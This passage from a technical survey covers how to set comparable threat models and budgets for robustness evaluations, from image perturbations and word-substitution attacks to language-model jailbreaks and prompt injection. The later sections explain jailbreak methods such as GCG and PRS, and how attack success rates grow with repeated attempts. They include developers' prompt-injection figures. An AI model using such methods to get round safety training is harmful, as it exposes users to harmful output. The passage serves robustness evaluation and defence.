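On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, but the detector missed only 0.33% of the images it altered. The detector missed 47.0% of those altered by DeepFool and 40.7% of those altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, both of which search for the smallest change that causes an error.

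This comparison reflects how the attacks use the budget more than whether the budget is suitable. The network had no adversarial training, so tiny changes could fool it. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner search for such changes, while most of AutoAttack's components search for the most harmful change within the budget. The ball of radius 8/255 contains every smaller $\ell_\infty$ change, so a model that is robust on the whole ball is robust to those too. Lorenz and colleagues also ran AutoAttack with smaller budgets and still found its changes easy to detect, but none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

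They also question whether CIFAR-10 results apply to larger images. On ImageNet, a detector given only the images missed 11.0% of AutoAttack's perturbations at 32 by 32 pixels and 4.3% at 64 by 64. Detection was therefore easier on the larger images, but the experiment doesn't test whether defences would rank differently on them.

### Accuracy-against-budget curves

A paper's results are easier to compare with others if it reports accuracy at many perturbation budgets. If another paper tests the same kind of perturbation at one of those budgets, the reader can look up the first paper's accuracy there.

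To draw such a curve, Dong and colleagues use binary search to find, for each image, the smallest budget at which an attack makes the model misclassify it. Suppose these budgets are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.09 for five images. At a budget of 0.03, the attack succeeds on two images, so accuracy is 60%. At 0.05, it succeeds on three, so accuracy is 40%.

The binary search assumes an attack that fails at one budget would also fail at every smaller one. This holds for a perfect attack but not always for a real one, so the search may overestimate the smallest budget needed to make the model misclassify an image. The curve is therefore still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

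Dong and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with TRADES and the other with ordinary adversarial training. Under an iterative attack at 8/255, the TRADES network had 56.8% accuracy and the other had 48.3%. The TRADES network was also ahead at a budget of 0.05 but behind at 0.15. Two papers, one testing only at 0.05 and the other only at 0.15, would rank the networks in opposite orders, and both could be right. Since 0.15 is about 38 brightness levels, someone concerned only with faint noise would still prefer the TRADES network.

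A robustness curve covers only one kind of perturbation, so it can't show whether 8/255 of noise is a harder test than a 10-degree rotation.

### Calibrating budgets against trained models

To compare different kinds of change, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in an earlier version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measure how well networks resist each attack after training against it. For attack $A$ with budget $\varepsilon$, they define the adversarial training accuracy, $\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon)$, as the best accuracy that such training achieves. A defence's score against $A$, called UAR (unforeseen attack robustness), compares its accuracy with this reference over six budgets:

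$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class part of ImageNet, they chose the budgets as follows:

1. The smallest candidate is the largest budget that hardly affects a network trained against the attack, leaving its accuracy within 3 points of the 87% that an ordinary network reaches on unaltered images.
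2. The largest candidate is the smallest budget that either pushes the trained network's accuracy below 25% or makes images confusing to people.
3. Between these limits, each candidate budget is twice the one before. Kang and colleagues selected the six whose reference accuracies were closest to those for $\ell_\infty$ noise.

The match is only approximate. The reference accuracies fall from 84.6% to 12.9% for $\ell_\infty$ noise, adding up to 362.8, but only from 85.8% to 64.7% for fog, adding up to 449.6. A defence that averages 30% accuracy under each attack would score $180/362.8=49.6\%$ against noise and $180/449.6=40.0\%$ against fog. The fog score is lower because the reference networks learned to resist fog better.

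The mUAR score averages UAR over six attacks: $\ell_1$ noise, an elastic warp, JPEG changes, fog, snow and Gabor noise, which covers the picture with stripe-like textures. Kang and colleagues advise against training on these six, so that mUAR measures how well a defence copes with new attacks. Some of their results are:

| Network trained against | UAR for $\ell_\infty$ noise | mUAR |
|---|---|---|
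| $\ell_\infty$ noise, 4 levels | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$ noise, 16 levels | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $\ell_2$ noise, length 2,400 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training against stronger $\ell_\infty$ noise raised the score for that noise by 17 points but lowered mUAR by almost 5, so the network with the best noise score in the table has the worst mUAR.

If the reference training against an attack goes badly, the reference accuracy is low, which raises every defence's score. The accuracies may also look high compared with AutoAttack results, because each attack had to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing an error of any kind.

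### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 defences against nine types of attack: three kinds of norm-bounded noise, StAdv, ReColorAdv, an elastic warp, two JPEG attacks and attacks within an LPIPS limit. Each type has 20 budgets, which makes 180 attacks.

Let $K$ contain these attacks and the case of no attack. Write $\mathrm{acc}(h,A)$ for the accuracy of defence $h$ under attack $A$, and $\mathrm{acc}^*(A)$ for the best accuracy that any model could reach. The competitiveness ratio measures how close a defence comes to this best accuracy. It has an average and a worst-case version:

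$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}(h)=\frac{100}{|K|}\sum_{A\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,A)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(A)},\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}(h)=100\times\min_{A\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,A)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(A)}$$

Nobody knows the best possible accuracy, so Dai and colleagues estimate it by training three ResNet-18 networks against each attack and averaging their accuracy. If these reference accuracies for three attacks are 80%, 50% and 20%, and a defence achieves 72%, 40% and 2%, it scores 90%, 80% and 10% of the reference. Its average score is 60% and its worst is 10%. A defence that uses a network larger than ResNet-18 can score above 100% on an attack.

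MultiRobustBench's average gives large budgets more weight than UAR does. Suppose a defence has 80% accuracy at a small budget and 6% at a large one, where the reference has 85% and 12%. UAR divides the sums, which gives $86/97=88.7\%$, while MultiRobustBench averages the two ratios, which gives 72.1%.

The reference networks also define the strength $s(A)$ of an attack $A$, which is their error rate under that attack. If they misclassify 40% of images under a certain $\ell_2$ attack and 41% under a certain colour attack, the attacks have strengths of 40 and 41, even though their budgets have different units. Strength measures how hard it is for ResNet-18 to learn to resist an attack, not how visible the attack is to people.

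The stability constant uses this scale to measure how much accuracy changes when a defence meets a different attack of similar strength. If $K_{\text{train}}$ contains the attacks seen in training, then

$$L_\alpha(h)=\max_{\substack{A_1\in K_{\text{train}},\;A_2\in K\\ A_1\ne A_2,\;|s(A_1)-s(A_2)|\le\alpha}}\frac{|\mathrm{acc}(h,A_1)-\mathrm{acc}(h,A_2)|}{|s(A_1)-s(A_2)|}$$

where $\alpha$ is 3 percentage points. If a defence keeps 55% accuracy under an attack of strength 40 and 35% under one of strength 41, that pair gives a value of 20. Lower values are better.

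The published constants are far larger, such as 4,947 for the defence with the highest worst-case ratio. Two accuracies can differ by at most 100 points, so if both quantities are percentages, a constant of 4,947 means the two attacks' strengths differ by at most about 0.02 points, or two test images in 10,000. Retraining the reference networks would probably shift the strengths by more than that. The constant may depend largely on which two attacks happen to have nearly equal strengths, which would also explain why Dai and colleagues found that changing $\alpha$ usually made no difference.

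### Average and worst-case rankings

The highest average ratio on MultiRobustBench was 67.76, but the highest worst-case ratio was only 3.30. The three defences with the best worst-case ratios ranked fourth to sixth by average ratio. A user who expects many kinds of attack equally often might choose the defence with the best average, but needs the worst-case ratio if the attacker can choose the most harmful attack.

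Dai and colleagues conclude that every defence does worse than random guessing in the worst case. A classifier that assigns every image the same class is right on 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set under any attack. Its worst-case ratio would therefore be at least 10, three times the best published score. Because such a classifier would be useless, the ratio has to be read alongside accuracy on unaltered images. The scores are probably so low partly because the budgets are large. The $\ell_\infty$ budgets, for example, go up to 0.1 (about 25 brightness levels), which is three times the usual limit.

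A single attack can also decide an average. In the 2023 revision, Kaufmann and colleagues replaced mUAR with UA2 (unforeseen adversarial accuracy), the plain average accuracy over eight attacks at one medium budget each. They checked with people that these budgets preserve the pictures' meaning. The results for the two ResNet-50s are:

| Attack | Trained against $\ell_\infty$ noise | Trained against $\ell_2$ noise |
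|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Wood-ring pattern | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Snow | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Glitch | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Elastic warp | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Pixelation | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Gabor noise | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Average (UA2) | 10.0% | 13.9% |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend $\ell_2$ training as the stronger baseline, but for these two networks its advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Without it, average accuracy is 10.4% for the $\ell_\infty$-trained network and 10.2% for the $\ell_2$-trained one, which reverses the ranking. A paper that reports such an average should also give the accuracy under each attack.

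### How budgets decide which attack dominates a union

Union accuracy involves no averaging, but it can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack, as *S2O* notes. An attack with a much larger budget than the others can therefore determine almost the whole score.

Kang and colleagues report reference accuracies for $\ell_\infty$ noise and Gabor noise, each from networks trained against that attack alone. The smaller accuracy is therefore a rough ceiling on what one such network could achieve on the union of the two attacks.

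| $\ell_\infty$ budget (levels) | Gabor budget | Reference accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ | Reference accuracy, Gabor | Rough ceiling on the union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,600 | 76.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| 8 | 400 | 66.9% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 32 | 12.5 | 12.9% | 79.8% | 12.9% |

A defence designed for Gabor noise would probably rank highest with the budgets in the first row, even if it handled $\ell_\infty$ noise rather poorly, and one designed for $\ell_\infty$ noise would probably rank highest with those in the last row. By choosing different budgets, both developers could honestly claim the best union accuracy for the same two kinds of perturbation. The budgets in the middle row test the two more evenly.

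Choosing budgets that give similar reference accuracies prevents one attack from dominating the union. However, the budgets then depend on what networks can learn to resist. If a real attacker can add much more Gabor noise than $\ell_\infty$ noise, a union in which one attack dominates may be the right test.

Two 2026 papers report progress on unions of the three usual norms. *S2O* claims the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for both sets of budgets it tests, measured with AutoAttack for each norm. *Robust CurveMoE* combines several specialised networks and chooses among them for each input. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, it reports 18.23% union accuracy, compared with 15.21% for multi steepest descent. On ImageNet-100, the figures are 39.65% and 35.84%.

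These comparisons are more informative than comparisons across papers, because each paper tests all its methods on one union of perturbation sets. But the 18.23% can't be compared with a CIFAR-10 result, since the classes and images also differ. Accuracy under each norm matters too. *Robust CurveMoE* kept 28.40% accuracy under $\ell_1$ attacks on CIFAR-100, so about 10% of the images withstood those attacks but failed under at least one of the other two norms.

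### Attacks seen in training and unforeseen attacks

A defence has an advantage when it is tested on the perturbation set it was trained on. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, the best score for each individual attack was above 80 and often above 90, but the best mUAR was 50.9, from a network trained against both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ noise. Training against both took twice the computation of $\ell_2$ training alone but raised mUAR by 0.2.

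Papers define an unforeseen attack in different ways. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) requires the test set of perturbations to strictly contain the training set. A model's robust accuracy on the test set then can't exceed its robust accuracy on the training set. Dai and colleagues use a broader classification based on which attacks the defender knows:

- With full knowledge, the defender knows every attack in the test.
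- With partial knowledge, the defender knows some of them.
- With no knowledge, the defender knows none of them.

When the perturbation sets are not nested, robust accuracy can be higher under an unforeseen attack than under the one used in training, for example if the unforeseen attack has a very small budget.

Under Dai and colleagues' definition, developers rely on knowledge of an attack when they train on it or use it to choose between models. A developer who trains 20 networks on noise and keeps the one that best resists snow can no longer call snow unforeseen. Kaufmann and colleagues forbid defenders to use their eight test attacks and provide 11 others for tuning.

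A fair comparison therefore separates results on attacks used to develop the defence from results on attacks held out for the final test. A defence may lead on the first group only because it was trained on the right perturbations, as may be the case with the defence by Hsiung and colleagues. To compare two training methods, the evaluator should use the same perturbation set, network design and data for both.

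A composite attack can be unforeseen even when the defender has trained on each of its operations. Rowe and colleagues trained networks on the union of spatial changes and noise, and these networks did far worse when the attacker could apply both at full budget. The composition contains the union, so it meets the stricter definition of an unforeseen attack. MultiRobustBench tests each attack separately, so its scores don't show how a defence would handle a chain of attacks. *CARBEN* tests chains, but Dai and colleagues criticise its colour changes and rotations as much weaker than ReColorAdv and StAdv.

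## Setting equal limits for attacks on text and language models

Text has no direct counterpart to a norm ball. Replacing one word can preserve a sentence's meaning or reverse it, and readers can see the change either way. Evaluators therefore have to define the perturbation set with several rules. Loosening any of these rules can raise an attack's success rate, even if its search has not improved.

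### What replaces the norm ball

Many attacks on text classifiers replace words with similar ones. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, define the set such an attack searches through a transformation $T$, which proposes altered texts, and constraints $C_1,\dots,C_m$, which accept or reject them:

$$S(x)=\{T(x)\;:\;C_j(x,T(x))\text{ holds for every } j\}$$

A text of $W$ words with $K$ possible substitutes for each word has $(K+1)^W-1$ altered versions before the constraints apply. For 20 words with 10 substitutes each, that is nearly $7\times10^{20}$, far too many to check.

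Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, divide the constraints into four kinds:

- Semantic constraints require the altered text to keep its meaning. Attacks usually check this with embeddings, which represent words or sentences as lists of numbers, and require a minimum cosine similarity between the original and the replacement.
- Grammatical constraints forbid new errors, which a grammar checker can detect.
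- Overlap constraints limit how many characters or words may change.
- Non-suspicion constraints require that readers can't tell that someone has altered the text.

The right limits depend on the attacker. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a detector needs correct grammar, but people who download a pirated document may not mind visible changes. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) also requires fluent language and an unchanged true label, and finds that most attacks it tests often fail both requirements.

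Attacks on language models need further limits, for example on the length and fluency of the text, the number of attempts, the amount of computation, and the attacker's access to the model's parameters and settings.

### Loosening one constraint

Suppose a classifier scores each word in a film review and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. In the review "great cast, gripping story", "great" and "gripping" score 2 each, and the other words score 0. The similarities and scores below are invented.

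| Original word | Substitute | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | fine | 0.92 | 1 |
| great | large | 0.60 | −1 |
| gripping | absorbing | 0.91 | 1 |
| gripping | clutching | 0.55 | −2 |

With a minimum similarity of 0.9, the attack can produce four versions, including the original. The lowest total is 2, so the classifier labels all four correctly. With a minimum of 0.5, it can produce nine versions, and "large cast, clutching story" has a total of −3.

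The attack tries every version in both cases, so the new failure comes entirely from the larger threat model. It is also doubtful that the attack succeeded, because "clutching story" no longer means what the reviewer wrote.

### Constraints matched to human judgement

Morris and colleagues studied two attacks that replace words with synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Jin and colleagues, who developed TextFooler, had reported a higher success rate for it than Alzantot and colleagues had for GeneticAttack. But TextFooler accepted substitutes with an embedding similarity as low as 0.5, while GeneticAttack used a threshold of 0.75.

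Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the altered texts kept their meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). A grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals.

They then used human ratings to choose stricter similarity thresholds for TextFooler, 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole sentences, and added the grammar checker. They did not change the search. The table gives attack success rates against BERT, a language model they had trained further for each classification task. The last column shows results without the word-similarity rule but with the other strict rules.

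| Dataset | Original constraints | Strict constraints | Strict, without word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| MR film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |

The attack's success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. Average ratings for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, so people roughly agreed that the texts kept their meaning. The word-similarity rule caused most of the drop in success. With that rule removed, success on IMDB was above the original rate, which may be because removing it also removes TextFooler's original minimum similarity of 0.5.

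To separate search from constraints, Morris and colleagues also ran both search methods under both sets of constraints, on 1,000 MR sentences:

| Search method | Original TextFooler constraints | Strict constraints |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's greedy search | 91.1% | 10.6% |
| GeneticAttack's genetic algorithm | 95.0% | 12.0% |

Changing the constraints moved the success rate by more than 80 points, while changing the search moved it by at most 4 points. GeneticAttack's search did better under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's reported advantage came from its looser constraints.

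The genetic algorithm made about 42 times as many queries to the model under the original constraints and 164 times as many under the strict ones, so its lead doesn't show that it is the better search with the same number of queries. The 91.1% is also 4.5 points above the 86.6% in the previous table, apparently for the same attack and dataset. That unexplained gap is larger than either difference between the searches.

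### Ten searches of the same sets

Yoo and colleagues compared ten versions of search algorithms on three fixed sets of rules for substituting words. The first set takes substitutes from neighbouring word embeddings, the second from a database called HowNet, and the third from WordNet, a dictionary of related words. All three require substitutes to be the same part of speech and the text to stay similar in meaning, although the measure of similarity differs.

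The table gives success rates against BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Search | Embeddings | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Most important words first | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
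| Beam search | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

The second method measures a word's importance by how much deleting it changes the model's answer. Beam search tries changes to every word and keeps the eight most promising texts after each round. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm combine and alter texts from a population of 60.

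Differences within a column are search gains, and some are large. Even so, the weakest search on the HowNet set succeeded 72.3% of the time, compared with 47.2% for the strongest search on the embedding set. A researcher who introduced random word order together with HowNet substitutes could have reported a 25-point improvement over particle swarm. That difference would not even measure an enlargement effect, because none of the three sets contains another.

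The ranking of search methods also depends on how many queries are allowed. On both review datasets, methods that rank words by importance did well with few queries, but greedy and beam search overtook them as the limit rose. Across all the experiments, particle swarm beat beam search by only 1.2 points on average but needed 6.3 times as many queries, even with one extreme case left out.

In the original genetic algorithm and particle swarm, combining two allowed texts could produce one that broke the constraints, which accidentally enlarged the threat model. Yoo and colleagues corrected this by checking the constraints after each combination. This check serves the same purpose as re-projection in image attacks.

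### A common fluency limit for language models

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a harmful request its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks read like ordinary prose and others like gibberish, so comparing attacks by success rate alone ignores the different limits they work under.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, propose a common limit based on how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in ordinary text. (Tokens are the words and word pieces that a language model processes.) They counted the pairs in a collection of a trillion tokens and estimated the probability $P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})$ that one token follows another. The perplexity of a window of eight tokens is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities of its seven pairs:

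$$\mathrm{PPL}=\Big(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\Big)^{1/7}$$

An input is allowed only if every such window has a perplexity below 38,276, as 99.9% of windows from ordinary text do. Suppose a common pair has probability 1/100 and a rare one has probability 1/1,000,000,000. A window of seven common pairs has a perplexity of 100, and replacing a common pair with a rare one multiplies the perplexity by 10. A window with two rare pairs therefore has a perplexity of 10,000 and passes, while one with three has a perplexity of 100,000 and fails.

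The limit doesn't depend on the model under attack, so the perturbation set is the same for every model. The threat model also restricts the attacker to one message and doesn't let them change the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Boreiko and colleagues let the attacker know all the model's parameters, though only one of their five attacks, GCG, needs this. They measure the attacker's computation in FLOPs, including computation by any other models the attack uses.

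They tested the attacks on ten models with 300 harmful requests. GCG and another attack, PRS, optimise text token by token. The other three, AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST, aim for fluent text from the start. These are the average success rates:

| Attack | No fluency limit | Limit applied to finished attacks | Attack adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
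| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(For GCG in the middle column, the paper prints 9%, but this is the sum of the ten models' rates. Their average is 0.9%.)

Applying the limit to finished attacks moved PRS from first place to last. Adapting each attack to search only allowed text restored the original order. The middle column measures how well a filter stops attackers who don't know about it, but it is a poor measure of robustness over the allowed set, because PRS had never searched that set. The adapted attacks searched it, but their 82% success rate is only a lower bound on how often an allowed jailbreak exists.

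The table doesn't compare success rates at equal computation, because each attack kept its own stopping rule. Boreiko and colleagues therefore also plot success against FLOPs, and the adapted PRS leads there too. However, PRS and AutoDAN start from text that people prepared in advance, and the FLOP count leaves out the work of preparing it.

A cap on computation can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Boreiko and colleagues compared the token-pair limit with one that uses the attacked model's own estimate of perplexity. PRS succeeded on 62% of 50 requests under both limits, but its median computation was 4.5 times as high under the second limit. An evaluator who capped computation between the two medians would probably have concluded that the second limit made the model more robust.

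A perplexity limit can also exclude ordinary writing. When Boreiko and colleagues translated the 300 requests, the limit rejected 69% of the Finnish versions and 29% of the German ones, but only 0.3% of the English originals. The same limit is therefore much stricter in some languages than in others.

### When success rates are comparable

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

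$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=2\%$, the chance of at least one success is 18% over 10 attempts, 64% over 50 and 87% over 100. One evaluator could report 2% and another 87% for the same attack on the same model, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and do so accurately.

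A 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues fails the first condition. They reported 89% success for their own method and 31% for GCG on a Llama 2 model. They generated one response per request for GCG but 392 for their own method, eight under each of 49 settings that control how the model picks its words. They then used a scoring model to choose the response most likely to count as a success. With 392 independent attempts per request, a method that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once on 98% of requests. The two methods also assume different access, because only Huang and colleagues' method requires an attacker who can change the settings.

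Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under most settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings made the responses more random. For example, a hypothetical model that always complies with two requests out of ten and never with the other eight has a rate of 20% on both measures. If it instead complies with each request 20% of the time, its single-response rate is still 20%, but its rate over 49 responses is almost 100%.

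Chouldechova and colleagues also questioned whether elaborate jailbreaks work better than simply repeating a request. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts per request, but they gave their baseline, the unaltered request, only one attempt. For one Llama 2 model, the baseline's success rate was 31%. It rose to 83% when Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unaltered requests 50 attempts. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88%, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges to score success, so the gap between 83% and 88% isn't reliable, but most of the methods may be no better than repeating the request.

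The second condition can fail because of the requests themselves. Chu and colleagues listed ten requests as breaking OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly break them. Counting answers to the other nine as successful attacks is like counting it as an error when an image classifier labels an upside-down 6 as a 9.

The judge, usually another language model, is a further source of error. If it recognises a share $\mathrm{TPR}$ of real successes and wrongly flags a share $\mathrm{FPR}$ of failures, a true success rate of $\alpha$ appears on average as

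$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose attacks on two models both have a true success rate of 50%. For the first model, the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly labels 30% of failures as successes, which gives a measured rate of 60%. For the second, the shares are 76% and 16%, which gives 46%. The judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly, yet the first model looks much less safe.

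A judge's false alarms matter more as the number of attempts grows. Boreiko and colleagues checked their judge against 2,000 responses that people had labelled, and it wrongly flagged 4% of the failed attacks as successes. If such errors were independent, a model that never complied would appear to comply at least once in 100 attempts on 98% of requests. An evaluator who counts the best of many attempts should therefore have people check the successes.

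### Attempts and access in developers' reports

Some developers now publish how often prompt injection succeeds within different numbers of attempts. This attack hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The attacker controls that material but not the user's request.

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 found that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with the safeguards. A success rate for this model should therefore be reported with the setting and safeguards as well as the number of attempts.

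Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 at one and 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model at up to 100 attempts. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula for independent attempts to each single-attempt rate.

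| Claude model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts, probably because some test scenarios are much easier to attack than others. As in the example with ten requests, the single-attempt rate can't show this variation, so an evaluator has to measure success at each number of attempts that matters.

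The rows can't be ranked together because the tests used different numbers of attempts and perhaps different attacks, so the fall from 33.6% for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% for Opus 5 doesn't measure progress. Comparisons within one benchmark at 15 attempts are more reliable. For these, Schneier on Security lists 2.0% for Opus 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Readers often can't make such comparisons from developers' documents. In a VentureBeat survey of documents from four developers, only Anthropic's showed how attack success grew with the number of attempts. OpenAI published a single score, and Google published no prompt-injection results.

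Reports of a zero attack success rate should also include the number of cases tested. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of possible scenarios, attacks of the same strength could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of them, at 95% confidence.

Recording only whether any attack succeeded doesn't distinguish between models when attackers get enough attempts. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models and broke every model at least once.

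Testers can also measure effort in time. The UK government reports that testers at its AI Security Institute once took minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, but took several hours with a later generation of models. Working time reflects the difficulty of finding an attack better than the number of attempts does, but it also depends on the testers' skill and tools, so these must be the same for a fair comparison of two models.

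## Writing and checking the robustness claim

Readers can check a robustness claim only if they know what the attacker may do. Carlini and colleagues point out that, without a threat model, a claimed defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. A composite attack needs a fuller description than a single attack because each operation has its own budget and may start from an image that an earlier operation has changed.

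### A reporting form, filled in for an invented evaluation

Suppose the developers of a CIFAR-10 defence report 54.0% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ noise of up to 8/255, and an evaluator then attacks the defence with a rotation, a brightness shift and noise. All the entries and results in this example are invented. In the formula, $R_\theta$ rotates the image by an angle $\theta$, $b$ is the brightness shift added equally to every pixel value, $\delta$ is the noise, and $c$ clips values to the range from 0 to 1.

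| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim under test | 54.0% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ noise of up to 8/255 around the original image |
| Perturbation set | $\{c(c(R_\theta(x)+b)+\delta):\lvert\theta\rvert\le 10^\circ,\ \lvert b\rvert\le 0.1,\ \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 8/255\}$ |
| Budgets and centres | Rotation: 10°, from the original. Brightness: 0.1, from the rotated image. Noise: 8/255, from the rotated and brightened image |
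| Permitted orders | Rotation, then brightness, then noise |
| Overall bound | None on the total change |
| Starting image | A random test image, which the attacker cannot choose |
| Attacker's goal | Any wrong class |
| Attacker's knowledge | Everything, including the parameters; the model has no random component |
| Computation | No limit in the threat model; the results table gives the amount used |
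| Membership check | A separate script reapplies the saved angle and shift and measures the remaining noise; three images exceeded the limit and count as unbroken |
| Convergence | Doubling the steps of the noise attack broke no further image |
| Released material | Model, code, attack settings and altered images |

The results all come from the same 1,000 test images. A pass is one forward or one backward computation through the model.

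| Attack | Passes per image | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 87.0% |
| Developers' attack on the original set: PGD, 20 steps | 40 | 54.0% |
| New attack on the original set: noise, 100 steps from 10 starts | 2,000 | 49.0% |
| Rotation alone: 21 angles | 21 | 75.0% |
| Brightness alone: 5 shifts | 5 | 83.0% |
| Ensemble of the three new attacks | 2,026 | 46.0% |
| Composition alone | 2,105 | 29.0% |
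| Composition and ensemble together | 4,131 | 28.0% |

The composition tries all 105 pairs of angle and shift, then runs 100 steps of the noise attack from each of the ten most harmful pairs. The evaluator estimates robust accuracy over the whole set by counting every image that any attack broke, which gives 28.0%. When comparing the composition with another attack, the evaluator counts only the images the composition itself broke, which gives 29.0%.

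A reader can use the table to check whether the composition's search missed failures. If the composition alone had left 50% accuracy, more than the ensemble's 46.0%, its search would have missed some, because the composition's set contains everything that the ensemble can reach. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this pattern "hardness inversion" in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation.

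### What published guidance asks for

Much of the form comes from the checklist by Carlini and colleagues. They ask evaluators to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, report the accuracy without an attack and all attack settings, test whether the attacks have converged, and release their code and models. They also ask evaluators to combine attacks image by image, as in the ensemble row.

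They also recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget, and an evaluator can attach this curve to the form for the noise component. Developers who claim general robustness should also test against rotations, common corruptions and random noise, without training on them.

Carlini and colleagues warn that the checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient" and that following it blindly can do harm. The appendix to a later revision of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) shows how this can happen. It goes through the checklist item by item, but its entry for a precise threat model mostly lists things the defence lacks, such as a detector or a denoiser, and gives no norm or budget. A form with a separate line for the formula makes such a gap easier to spot.

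The line for the starting image comes from Gilmer and colleagues, who ask whether the attacker has to start from a random image or may choose one. In their "test set attack", the attacker submits unaltered images until the model makes a mistake. The invented model misclassifies 13% of unaltered images, so this attack would take about eight attempts on average. Gilmer and colleagues also want authors who claim a security benefit to describe at least one real system with attackers who fit the threat model.

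*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a minimum for the attacker, who should know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model.

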